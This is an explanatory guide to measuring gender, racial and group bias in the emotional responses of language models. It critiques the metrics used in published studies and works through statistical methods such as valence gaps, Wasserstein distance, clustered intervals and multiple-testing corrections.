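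Results differ when the model predicts someone else's feelings. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote male and female versions of 1,000 captions describing people in photographs. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, chose each person's likely emotions from a list of 26. The researchers then compared how often the models assigned each emotion to men and to women.

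They conclude that three of the six models show bias on at least one emotion. But only 4 of their 155 comparisons have a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about eight. The results therefore provide no good evidence of gender bias in any of these models, but they don't rule it out, because the comparison uses totals, in which opposite changes in different captions would cancel out.

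Newer models may still have the stereotype, since Herbert and colleagues changed the question, the type of event and the number of emotions allowed as well as the models. A caption that describes what someone is doing and where may also leave less room for assumptions than a one-line event. To find the cause, a tester could give one model the same events twice, first asking it to play a role and then asking it to predict another person's emotion.

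### Empathy gaps between groups

The group of the person judging may matter as well as the group of the person judged. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave the model a role, such as "You are a White person", and showed it an event described by a member of the same group or a different one. The prompt named the emotion, and the model rated its strength from 0 to 100. This combines performance with prediction, because the model plays one person estimating another's feelings.

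The 6,050 events covered twelve emotions, including boredom, pride and relief. The identifiers were 21 nationalities, five religions and 18 names for four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers paired every identifier with itself and with every other identifier in its category. Pairs from the same group, such as "a Black person" judging "an African American", are ingroup pairs.

They averaged the ratings for each pair over all events and put the averages on a common scale:

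**standardised rating = (pair's average − average of all pairs) ÷ standard deviation of all pairs**

**empathy gap = mean standardised rating of ingroup pairs − mean standardised rating of outgroup pairs**

A positive gap means the model predicted stronger feelings when both people belonged to the same group. With the default prompt, Hou and colleagues found a positive gap for race and nationality in all four models they tested. For religion, the gap was clear in only two.

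These standardised gaps are hard to compare between models because the standard deviation varies so much. Multiplying each gap by the paper's standard deviation converts it approximately into points on the 100-point scale. The table gives the converted gaps for race.

| Model | Published gap | Standard deviation, in points | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 15.37 | about 27 |
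| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 | 4.46 | about 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 1.14 | about 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 1.13 | about 0.7 |

The published gap for Llama 3.1 8B is three times as large as Mistral's, but in points it is about forty times as large. A user might therefore notice the difference in Llama. Two other small models show a difference of less than one point in a hundred, though it is consistent enough that it is unlikely to result from chance.

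The wording of the role also affected Llama 3.1 8B's results. When the prompt told the model to stay in strict accordance with its identity, the gap for race rose from 1.73 to 2.18. But with that wording, the researchers excluded 43% of the events because of refusals, compared with under 2% before, so the two gaps come from different sets of events.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the lowest intensity rating for any pair of nationalities when it played a Palestinian judging an Israeli's emotion. The model may have been acting out a known conflict, as the role invites it to do. A low rating is also weak evidence of low empathy, since someone can estimate another person's distress accurately without caring about it. Hou and colleagues treat intensity only as a proxy for empathy.

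### Reactions to true and false news

In their study of headlines, AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether differences between groups persist when the model is told whether a story is true. GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to 300 false and 300 true headlines from fact-checking sites. The models played twelve people, one for each combination of race (Asian, Black or White), gender and age (25 or 60). They reacted by choosing one of three words on each of six scales. One scale, for example, offered "calm", "neutral" and "angry". Each model saw every headline once without a label and once, in a separate conversation, with a label saying whether it was true or false.

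The researchers ran each prompt six times, once for each possible order of the three words, and kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. This guards against models that pick an option because of its position.

To isolate the effect of the labels, they also ran 1,000 headlines of each kind without assigning a group. Labelling false headlines as false raised the share of positive answers from 15% to 68% and lowered the share of negative answers from 57% to 13%. Labelling true headlines as true changed little. Relief is a plausible response to learning that an alarming story is false, but the labelled prompt also told the model to reflect on its response, which may explain part of the change.

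The labels didn't remove the tendency to give Black personas more negative feelings than White ones. Of the 92 usable comparisons across all conditions, 82 showed this tendency significantly, eight showed no significant difference, and two went significantly the other way. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap grew on five of the six scales after the false label. On confidence, scored from 0 to 2, it grew from 0.14 to 0.59. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap narrowed or reversed, but on four scales the model gave almost every persona the same positive answer, which left too little variation to compare.

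Some of the largest racial differences were in ratings of anger. After the false label, GPT-5.4 mini's odds of giving a calmer rating were about one-seventh as high for Black personas as for White ones. Gender differences were smaller and varied between models. With unlabelled headlines, Nemotron rated women as less angry than men but more "controlled", with no significant difference in mood, so a test of mood alone would have missed both differences.

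A model might give a Black persona a more negative reaction because some news does affect Black people more. To check this, two of the researchers identified 42 headlines about race, immigration or policing. If the models were responding to the content, the gap should be concentrated in those headlines. It was almost the same in the other 558, with median odds ratios of 0.61 and 0.59, where 1 would mean no difference. This favours a general association between Black personas and negative feelings, although 42 headlines allow only a rough estimate.

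### When a difference might be real

People in different groups may feel differently about the same event because of their past experiences or what the event means for them. A model that accurately predicts such a difference isn't showing a stereotype. Only data from people can distinguish an accurate prediction from a stereotype, and Herbert and colleagues state that they have no such data for gender.

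ISEAR provides a partial check, since it records what each person felt. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared these records with the answers of Llama 2 13B, which this time had to choose from the survey's seven emotions. The model overused "anger" when playing a man and "sadness" when playing a woman. As a man, it recognised 93% of the anger events, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. As a woman, it recognised 49% of the anger events and 98% of the sad events, but only 46% of its "sadness" answers were correct. In this model at least, the pattern doesn't match what people reported.

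However, the survey can't show whether men get angry more often than women. The researchers asked for events that fitted each of seven emotions, so the survey's design determined how often each emotion appears (about 1,095 times). Each event also comes from one person, so nobody knows how someone of another gender would have reacted to it.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also compared their models' answers with ISEAR, country by country. The models matched people's answers on 85% (Australia) to 98% (Zambia) of joy events, but on only 20% (Australia and the United States) to 65% (Malawi) of shame events. Adding "male" to the role increased agreement on anger, but a model that answers "anger" more often will match more anger events even if it is no better at telling which events make men angry. The increase is also exactly five percentage points in 15 of the 16 countries. Separate samples rarely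 change so evenly, so these figures need to be recalculated from the raw answers before anyone relies on them.

Testers could get better data by showing the same events to many people in each group and asking what they would feel. They could then compare the gap between the groups' answers with the gap in the model's answers. Suppose 45% of men and 40% of women say that three weeks without heating would make them angry. A model with a five-point gap would reflect that difference, while one with a 60-point gap would greatly exaggerate it.

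The answers should come from members of the group, because observers bring their own stereotypes. Herbert and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which adults watched identical reactions from a baby and tended to describe them as anger if they believed it was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl. Self-reports can also be wrong, since a man who has learned to hide sadness may not admit to it. Anonymity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

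Existing comparisons with human data give mixed results. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) found that differences between personas "only loosely" reflected human data. For instance, the models didn't reproduce the finding that people from African-Islamic cultures reported the most anger. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 405B with participants in a user study and found broadly similar patterns across groups, with gender as one of the exceptions.

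*Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) used Facebook reactions to events such as the launch of the US suicide hotline 988, and found that differences between people and personas remained. Unlike ISEAR, Facebook data includes many people's reactions to the same event. But clicking "angry" is public, and people who feel little may not click, so the counts show what groups express in public rather than what their members feel.

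## Turning responses into a bias score

A test produces hundreds of labels or sentiment scores for each group. These must be reduced to a number to compare the groups, and the wrong formula can show a false bias or hide a real one. For example, in the affective half of MIST, a model labels its own sentence "comedy" or "tragedy", and the published results support different conclusions when the groups are compared directly.

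### MIST's two rates

Li and colleagues calculate two rates for each model:

**favourable rate = reference-group trials labelled comedy ÷ all reference-group trials**

**unfavourable rate = target-group trials labelled tragedy ÷ all target-group trials**

They interpret a high value of either rate as stronger bias. But each rate uses only one group, so it can't show a difference between groups. A model that labels every sentence "comedy" has a favourable rate of 1, the highest possible, and an unfavourable rate of 0, even though it treats the groups identically.

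Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tends to favour advantaged groups because it labelled 77.7% of the sentences about them comedy, but it also labelled 78.0% of the sentences about disadvantaged groups comedy. They also find that models with a high comedy rate for advantaged groups usually have a low tragedy rate for disadvantaged groups, and vice versa. They conclude that some models amplify good feeling towards advantaged groups while others amplify bad feeling towards disadvantaged ones. A model that ignores the group would produce the same pattern. If it labels 78% of all sentences comedy and the rest tragedy, its two rates are 78% and 22%.

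The valence gap makes the missing comparison. It is the positive rate for the reference group minus the positive rate for the target group:

**valence gap = share of reference-group trials labelled comedy − share of target-group trials labelled comedy**

If every answer is either comedy or tragedy, this equals the sum of MIST's two rates minus 1. The word association score, from the other half of MIST, has the same form, so it does compare the groups.

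### The gaps in the published results

The table gives the published percentages and the gap in percentage points. The remaining answers were neutral.

| Model | Comedy, reference | Comedy, target | Valence gap | Tragedy, reference | Tragedy, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.2 | 45.2 | 8.0 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5 | 21.2 | 5.3 | 73.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7 | 78.0 | −0.3 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
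| Llama 2 70B | 36.8 | 37.2 | −0.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.7 | 57.4 | −0.7 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.0 | 35.2 | −1.2 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.7 | 27.9 | −1.2 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 27.9 | −1.2 | 72.5 | 70.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that all eight models show bias between groups, but only GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1 labelled noticeably more sentences as comedy for the advantaged groups. The other six models showed almost no difference, with gaps of about one point or less in favour of the disadvantaged groups.

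The rows for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are identical, including the neutral answers. Two models from different companies are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on six figures, so this is probably a copying error. Readers can't tell from the table which model the figures belong to.

The totals also mix race, gender and health in different proportions. Health words make up 12 of the 22 reference identifiers but only 12 of the 42 target identifiers. Suppose a model labels 60% of sentences comedy after any name, 50% after any gender word and 40% after any health word, whichever group the word refers to. If MIST used every identifier equally often, the reference group would average 47% and the target group 52%. The gap of −5 points would come entirely from the mix of words. Calculating the gap within race, gender and each health topic, then averaging the gaps, avoids this problem.

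### How certain is GPT-4 Turbo's gap?

The size of the gap also depends on chance. The usual standard error for a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ answers, is:

**standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)**

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap. Li and colleagues ran 1,500 trials per model but don't report how many concerned each group. If they drew all 64 identifiers equally often, about 516 trials concerned the reference group and 984 the target group. If all the answers were also valid and independent, the 95% interval for GPT-4 Turbo's 8.0-point gap is about 2.7 to 13.3 points.

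The assumed number of valid answers may be too high. With about 1,200, as in the word association half, the interval would widen slightly, to between 2.1 and 13.9.

A bigger worry is that the trials may not be independent. MIST put each of 500 identifier-object pairs into three templates, so three sentences pair Amina with a bottle. If the model tends to give all three the same label, the 1,500 trials contain less information than 1,500 independent ones would. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without an allowance for clusters. The allowance tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark but raised it by only 10% on another, so estimating the effect requires the raw answers.

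The most cautious assumption is that all three templates always receive the same label. GPT-4 Turbo's 1,500 trials then amount to 500 observations, and the interval runs from about −1.2 to 17.2, which includes zero. The true correlation between the templates' labels is probably somewhere between 0 and 1, and the interval excludes zero only if that correlation is below about 0.63.

Trials that use the same name may also give similar results. Each identifier appears with about eight objects, so if GPT-4 Turbo reacts to "Ethan" specifically, all eight results will reflect that. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) averages the results for each politician, country or company over all the sentences that mention it. The study has 1.9 billion data points, but a comparison of left-wing and right-wing politicians based on these averages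 would include only 984 politicians. Averaging the same way in MIST would leave 22 reference and 42 target identifiers.

Small gaps need intervals as much as large ones do. Claude's gap is only −0.3 points, but its interval runs from −8.0 to 7.4 under the cautious assumption about templates. The data are therefore consistent with equal treatment and also with a gap nearly as large as GPT-4 Turbo's.

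To claim that a model treats groups equally, the tester has to decide before the test which gap would be too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. If the limit is three points in either direction, the whole interval must lie between −3 and 3. Claude's interval extends beyond those limits, even if all 1,500 trials are counted as independent.

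### The Edu-MMBias index

*Edu-MMBias*, in which models judge an abstract texture after seeing a student's portrait, uses a formula that does compare the groups:

**index = 0.5 + 0.5 × (mean score for the reference group − mean score for the target group)**

Each score lies between 0 and 1. An index of 0.5 means both groups have the same average. A higher value favours the reference group, and a lower one favours the target group.

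The formula also works for MIST if comedy counts as 1, neutral as 0.5 and tragedy as 0. GPT-4 Turbo's means are then 0.534 and 0.453, which gives an index of about 0.54. Claude's are 0.865 and 0.867, which gives about 0.50.

An index of 0.54 describes the same result as a gap of eight points, though it may look less serious. The formula halves every difference to keep the index between 0 and 1, so the gap is twice the index's distance from 0.5.

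In *Edu-MMBias*, each score also includes the model's stated confidence. One conversion that fits the paper's description counts "pleasant" with a confidence of 90 as 0.95 and "unpleasant" with the same confidence as 0.05. If a model answers "pleasant" after every portrait, with a confidence of 90 for one group and 80 for the other, the index is 0.525. A model that is always fully confident but answers "pleasant" after 80% of one group's portraits and 75% of the other's also gets 0.525. Readers can't tell from the index that only the second model gave different answers.

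Because the index is based on a difference, it can't show whether both groups' ratings are high or low. The "positivity shield" the researchers describe can therefore appear only in the groups' average scores. Anyone who reports both the index and the averages should specify which one a value of 0.5 refers to.

### Neutral answers and refusals

MIST's valence gap counts a neutral answer as not comedy. A tester could also count neutral as halfway between comedy and tragedy, or leave neutral answers out. The table applies all three methods to the same made-up answers. Of 100 sentences about the reference group, a model labels 30 comedy, 10 tragedy and 60 neutral. For the target group, the numbers are 45, 15 and 40.

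| Treatment of neutral answers | Reference | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not comedy | 30% | 45% | −15 |
| Count as half | 60% | 65% | −5 |
| Leave out | 75% | 75% | 0 |

When this model labels a response comedy or tragedy, it chooses comedy three times out of four for both groups. The groups differ only in how often they receive either label. A gap of −15 points would make this difference look like a preference for the target group, while the tragedy labels would suggest the opposite, since the target group also receives more of those.

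Llama 2 70B answered neutrally in 60.7% of reference trials and 60.1% of target trials. Because these rates are so similar, its gap stays small under every method, at −0.4, −0.1 and 0.4 points, although the sign changes. Comparisons between models are much more sensitive to how neutral answers are treated. Llama 2's share of comedy labels is 37%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, when neutral answers are included, but rises to 94%, the same as Claude's, when they are excluded.

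Discarding refusals can hide unequal treatment. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in roles such as tenant or co-worker. Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain its ratings in 43 of 60 responses about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

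Scoring the refusals along with the other responses didn't reveal this difference. The researchers had other models judge whether each response was biased, and the two judges that drew useful distinctions mostly rated polite refusals as unbiased. One of them, Mistral, flagged responses about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as those about Americans when refusals were excluded. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 3.78, so Llama appeared to treat the group it refused more often more fairly than before.

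Even refusals are easy to miscount. In a second set of prompts, Llama often wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. A filter that matched only straight apostrophes missed 20 refusals about North Koreans, which lowered the ratio between the groups' refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

*Edu-MMBias* counts a refusal as 0.5 in a separate task where the model chooses between two students, so a model that refuses every choice gets a perfect score. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the score for the answers. A tester can also calculate the gap twice, counting every refusal first as comedy and then as tragedy. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 sentences about Ethan comedy and 40 tragedy. For Kwame, it labels 48 comedy and 32 tragedy and refuses 20 times. The gap is zero among the answers alone, but could be anywhere from −8 to 12 points depending on how the model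 would have labeled the sentences it refused.

### When the averages match but the scores don't

Free-text scoring usually produces a number for each text instead of a label, and averaging these numbers can hide a difference. Suppose a scorer rates stories from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), with 0.5 as neutral. If half of the stories about Ethan score 0 and the other half score 1, they average 0.5, the same as a set of stories about Kwame that are all neutral.

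The Wasserstein distance detects this. If both groups have the same number of scores, the tester sorts each list from lowest to highest, pairs scores of the same rank, and averages the absolute differences. Here every pair differs by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5.

*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used this distance because it doesn't depend on the tester's choice of cut-off between positive and negative. It equals the absolute gap in positive rates, averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 1. Half of Ethan's stories are positive whether the cut-off is above or below 0.5, while all of Kwame's are positive below 0.5 and none are above it, so the gap is 50 points in both cases.

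In the study's opening example, GPT-2 wrote 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we" and 1,000 of the same text about an accountant. Google's sentiment tool rated the baker's continuations more positively, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13. For the full evaluation, the researchers trained two models of their own, one on Wikipedia and one on news articles. They wrote ten templates each for countries, occupations and first names, and sampled 1,000 continuations for every identifier in every template.

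Three tools scored the text. The simplest, which only counts positive and negative opinion words, was the least accurate. On 100 sentences, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the other two.

Huang and colleagues combine the distances in two ways:

**individual measure = average distance between two identifiers in the same template, over all pairs and templates**

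**group measure = average distance between one group's scores and the scores of all groups together**

The individual and group measures can disagree completely. Suppose one template always yields a score of 1 for men and 0 for women, and another template does the reverse. The distance within each template is 1, so the individual measure is 1. Across both templates, half of each group's scores are 0 and half are 1, so the group measure is 0. The individual measure detects differences that depend on the situation, while the group measure detects those that persist across situations.

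The group measure also produces smaller numbers because it compares a group's scores with the scores of all groups, itself included. With two groups of equal size, the measure is half the distance between them.

Neither measure shows which group fares better, so the tester should also publish the difference in means. The distance is never smaller than that difference. If the two are equal, one group does at least as well as the other at every cut-off. If the distance is much larger, the groups differ mainly in how their scores are spread. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) similarly separates the average from the spread when it compares models' decisions with people's.

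Chance also inflates the distance between two sets of scores. A distance can't be negative, so even two samples of text about the same person will have a distance above zero. If every score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, two samples of 50 will differ by about 0.08 on average. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark for randomness in models' answers, corrects for this by mixing the two sets of scores, splitting them randomly in half 999 times, and subtracting the average distance between the halves from the original distance.

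Using human ratings, Huang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.333 between sentences about a designer and sentences about an accountant in the original model, and 0.056 after training to reduce bias. With 50 sentences per occupation, chance alone could produce a distance of 0.056, so the training may have reduced bias more than that figure suggests.

The country results need more caution. The researchers tried a long list of countries and kept ten whose names tended to produce the most positive or most negative text, such as Denmark and Syria. This is a sensible way to test a remedy for bias, but the average distance between these ten overstates the distance between countries in general.

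A low distance can also mean that the model's output has little to do with its prompt. When Huang and colleagues pushed one model too hard towards equal sentiment, it wrote nearly the same irrelevant text about a sheriff and a designer. Even a milder setting in the news model reduced the share of continuations that an automatic check classed as relevant to the occupation prompts from 17.9% to 5.9%. Comparing models by distance therefore also requires checking that their texts are still relevant to the prompts.

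### Comparing matched prompts

Counterfactual pairs allow a more precise comparison than two separate averages, because subtracting Kwame's result from Ethan's on the same prompt removes the influence of the prompt itself. Miller recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same calculation works for two groups:

**paired standard error = √(a² + b² − 2abr)**

Here a and b are the standard errors of the two groups' rates, and r is the correlation between their results on the same prompts.

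Suppose a tester gives a model 300 prompts, each once with the name Ethan and once with Kwame. The model labels 180 of Ethan's sentences comedy (60%) and 159 of Kwame's (53%). If the tester treats these as two separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point gap is −0.9 to 14.9 points. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, analyzing the same answers as pairs narrows the interval to between 1.4 and 12.6 points.

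McNemar's test serves the same purpose when labels have only two values. It uses only the prompts on which the two names received different labels. In this example, 48 prompts led to comedy for Ethan and tragedy for Kwame, and 27 did the opposite. If both outcomes were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.02.

The label changed on 75 of the 300 prompts, or 25%, but most of these changes cancelled out. The share of changed answers, called the flip rate, is therefore a poor measure of bias. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that changing a patient's gender altered DeepSeek-R1's answer to 14.9% of medical questions, while rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered the answer to 14.1%. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study with rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same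 method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

The Wasserstein distance also needs such a baseline, because changes in either direction increase it. A tester can reword each prompt slightly, keep the name, and measure the distance between the responses to the two versions. A distance of 0.10 between Ethan and Kwame is weak evidence of bias if rewording Ethan's prompt produces 0.09.

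If the 300 prompts consist of 100 objects in three templates, the three pairs for each object are still related, so the results are clustered even after pairing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles this by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. In this example, the tester would draw 100 objects at random, allowing repeats, keep all the results for each object, and recalculate the gap. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the interval. The paper cites research that found that the usual standard errors in language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

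A mixed-effects model can account for variation across names, objects and templates at once. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) uses one to estimate the effect of gender while treating templates and trait words as random samples from a larger set. The same approach suits an affective test because the 30 objects stand for everyday things in general.

In a worked example by Miller, a second answer to every question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. A test therefore still needs many different prompts. Setting the temperature to zero changes the behaviour being tested, so it can't replace repeated answers.

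### Correcting for many groups

MIST's identifiers fall into 16 categories, from American names to mental illness, which makes 120 pairs of categories to compare. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about six pairs would show a significant difference by chance even if the model treated all the categories alike.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For MIST's eight models, the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006. If all trials count as independent, GPT-4 Turbo's gap is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.003, but DeepSeek-R1's is not, at about 0.02. Under the cautious assumption about templates, neither gap is significant even before the correction.

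Correction changed the results of two published audits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models for racial bias in résumé screening, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant after correction. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) made 720 comparisons between models playing people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant backgrounds in knowledge tests. Five were significant before correction and two after.

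Bonferroni is strict and can hide real differences when there are many groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is milder. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results instead of trying to prevent any false finding at all. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold:

**threshold = 0.05 × position in the list ÷ number of comparisons**

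All results up to the last one below its threshold count as significant. If five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four are significant.

A multiple-testing correction covers only the tests it is applied to. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the individual words within each comparison, but not across its nine domains, its models or its measures. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive, which is the right way to present uncorrected results.

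Choosing a few comparisons in advance keeps the penalty for multiple comparisons small. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They fixed their main test before collecting the data and planned 36 comparisons, none of which was significant after correction. Readers can trust this result more than a single significant gap that someone picked from hundreds after seeing the answers, such as the gap between two racial categories in Guidetti and Ryan's data.

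### What to report

A published score is useful only if readers can recalculate it. Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and clusters beside every result, with the standard error underneath. For an affective test, it is just as important to report the labels for each group. The table shows a minimal report for the constructed comparison of Ethan and Kwame.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
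| Prompts | 100 objects in 3 templates, each with both names |
| Labels for Ethan | 180 comedy, 120 tragedy |
| Labels for Kwame | 159 comedy, 141 tragedy |
| Neutral answers and refusals | 0 for Ethan, 0 for Kwame |
| Pairs with different labels | 48 favour Ethan, 27 favour Kwame |
| Valence gap | 7 points in Ethan's favour |
| 95% interval | 1.4 to 12.6, if all pairs are independent |
| Comparisons made | 1, chosen before the test |

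The tester still needs to compute a version of the interval that resamples whole objects, and one pair of names is weak evidence about the groups they represent. If the tester uses more names, each one should get its own row of labels. MIST's table gives only totals for all advantaged and all disadvantaged identifiers. Counts for each identifier, object and template would show whether GPT-4 Turbo's eight points come from race, gender or a few sad words about health.

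## Deciding what a difference in valence means

Suppose the housing charity finds that its model's summaries are positive 12 percentage points less often for disabled tenants' letters than for other tenants' letters. The confidence interval is well away from zero and the scorer treats both groups alike, so the charity can be confident that the gap exists, but it doesn't yet know the cause. The word "disabled" may lower the score by itself, the letters may describe worse housing, or they may differ in some other way, such as how much rent the tenant owes. To find out, the charity has to vary one of these while holding the others constant.

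### The meaning of the identifier

In MIST's health tests, Li and colleagues compare words for misfortunes, such as "Impairment" and "Depression", with words for things people want, such as "Wellness" and "Emotional Stability". A difference in valence between the two sets may therefore reflect the valence of the conditions themselves rather than an attitude toward people who have them.

Even an identifier that refers to a person, such as "a neighbour who has depression", still puts the condition in the prompt. The tester can estimate how much the condition contributes to the difference in valence by also testing words that are about as pleasant or unpleasant as the identifiers but don't name a group. Published lists that rate thousands of words for valence make these matches easier to find. The table shows made-up results for the share of sentences labelled "tragedy".

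| Words in the prompt | Unpleasant word | Pleasant word | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Depression" and "wellness" | 80% | 35% | 45 |
| "Drought" and "harvest" | 75% | 40% | 35 |

Here the valence of the words could account for about 35 of the 45 points, leaving 10 that need another explanation.

A word can also have a valence that its dictionary meaning doesn't show. "Cause" is neutral, but people mostly write it near words like "damage" and "illness", whereas "restore" tends to appear near "peace" and "health". Linguists call this semantic prosody. Molly Apsel and Michael Jones, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave four models a word association test with eight such words in place of social groups. On average, the models paired words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. A group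 noun such as "refugee", which often appears in reports of war, may pick up valence in the same way. The matched words should therefore include some neutral ones that usually appear in bad contexts.

Even when the valence concerns people, it may reflect what has happened to them rather than what they are like. *Are members of low status groups perceived as bad, or badly off?* tested this distinction in people. In two of its three studies, participants learned to associate an invented group, the Noffians, with words such as "oppressed" and "victimized". This increased their measured automatic prejudice against Noffians, although the words describe what others had done to the group. *Do negative implicit associations imply negative attitudes* (Andreychik and Gill, 2012) found that the same score can mean different things in different people. Among participants who rejected external explanations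 for a group's position, such as discrimination, negative associations predicted openly negative attitudes. Among those who accepted such explanations, negative associations went with a general tendency to feel empathy.

A model has no measurable tendency to feel empathy, but its scores have the same ambiguity. "Amina waited eleven weeks for a ramp" and "Amina lied about the ramp" are both negative, but only the second is unfavourable to Amina. Raters can sort the negative sentences by whether the person does something bad or something bad happens to them. If nearly all the extra negative sentences about disabled tenants describe bad things happening to them, the charity has little evidence of hostility. The charity may still have a problem, because a model that always writes about disabled people as victims is stereotyping them.

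### Subtracting the score of a reference text

Accurate text can also be negative because of its subject. One of the BOLD prompts that Haq and Saldías used begins "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and no accurate ending would flatter anarchists. To allow for this, they compared each answer with the Wikipedia sentence from which the prompt came:

**relative negative regard = negative-regard score of the answer − negative-regard score of the Wikipedia text**

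Each score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the text presents its subject unfavourably. A result of zero means the answer is as negative as Wikipedia, a result above zero means it is more negative, and a result below zero means it is less negative.

Subtracting the reference can reverse a conclusion, as these constructed scores show.

| Country described | Model's text | Reference text | Difference |
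|---|---|---|---|
| Recently at war | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| At peace | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The model's text is 0.18 more negative about the country at war than about the country at peace. Compared with the references, however, the model adds more negativity about the country at peace.

Subtracting the Wikipedia score matters only when the groups have different reference texts. In their main comparison, Haq and Saldías changed the user's identity but kept the same BOLD prompts, so the Wikipedia score is the same for each profile and cancels out, except where an answer is missing. The subtraction does affect their comparison of topics, because prompts about politics and gender come from different articles.

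The differences between users were small. When users stated their identity, relative negative regard was 0.005 lower for a Black user and 0.008 lower for a Singaporean user than for a White one. When only the dialect of the instruction suggested the identity, it was 0.006 higher for African American English and 0.016 higher for Singaporean English than for Standard English. Haq and Saldías interpret the lower scores to mean that the answers were less negative than Wikipedia, and suspect that safety training causes overcorrection when a prompt contains words like "Black". But the lower score for Black users only means that their answers were slightly milder than those White users received, and both sets of answers could still have been harsher than Wikipedia.

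Refusals may explain part of even this small difference. One of the two models, Gemma, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. Refused prompts have no regard score, and Haq and Saldías note that refusals removed the most controversial prompts. Their analysis adjusts for how negative each prompt tends to be, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

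Wikipedia is also an imperfect standard. If its articles about a group focus heavily on crime, a model that repeats this emphasis will score zero. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that Wikipedia is biased in coverage and viewpoint, and that a short prompt has many valid endings. A second reference, such as responses to the same prompts by members of the group, would show how much the result depends on Wikipedia.

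### Comparing a summary with its source

When a model summarises something, the original document is a much better reference. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, used interviews in which 154 Black and White Americans described their lives as the chapters of a book. Three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, each summarised every interview five times. The researchers scored the words in the summaries and in the interviewee's own answers for valence and other qualities, and calculated:

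**shift = 2 × (summary score − transcript score) ÷ (|summary score| + |transcript score|)**

The summary score is the average over the five summaries, and the vertical bars mean that we ignore any minus sign. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a shift of 0.095, or roughly 10%. The formula exaggerates changes in rare features. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gives a shift of 0.67. A tester should therefore publish the original scores as well.

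Most scores were higher in the summaries than in the transcripts. Subbiah and colleagues suggest this is because summaries pack more information into fewer words. They also prompted the models to focus on how the person finds meaning in life, which invites an uplifting account. Both influences apply to everyone, so differences between groups are more informative than the overall shift. Valence rose significantly more for White men than for some other groups, although the researchers note that such shifts were often small.

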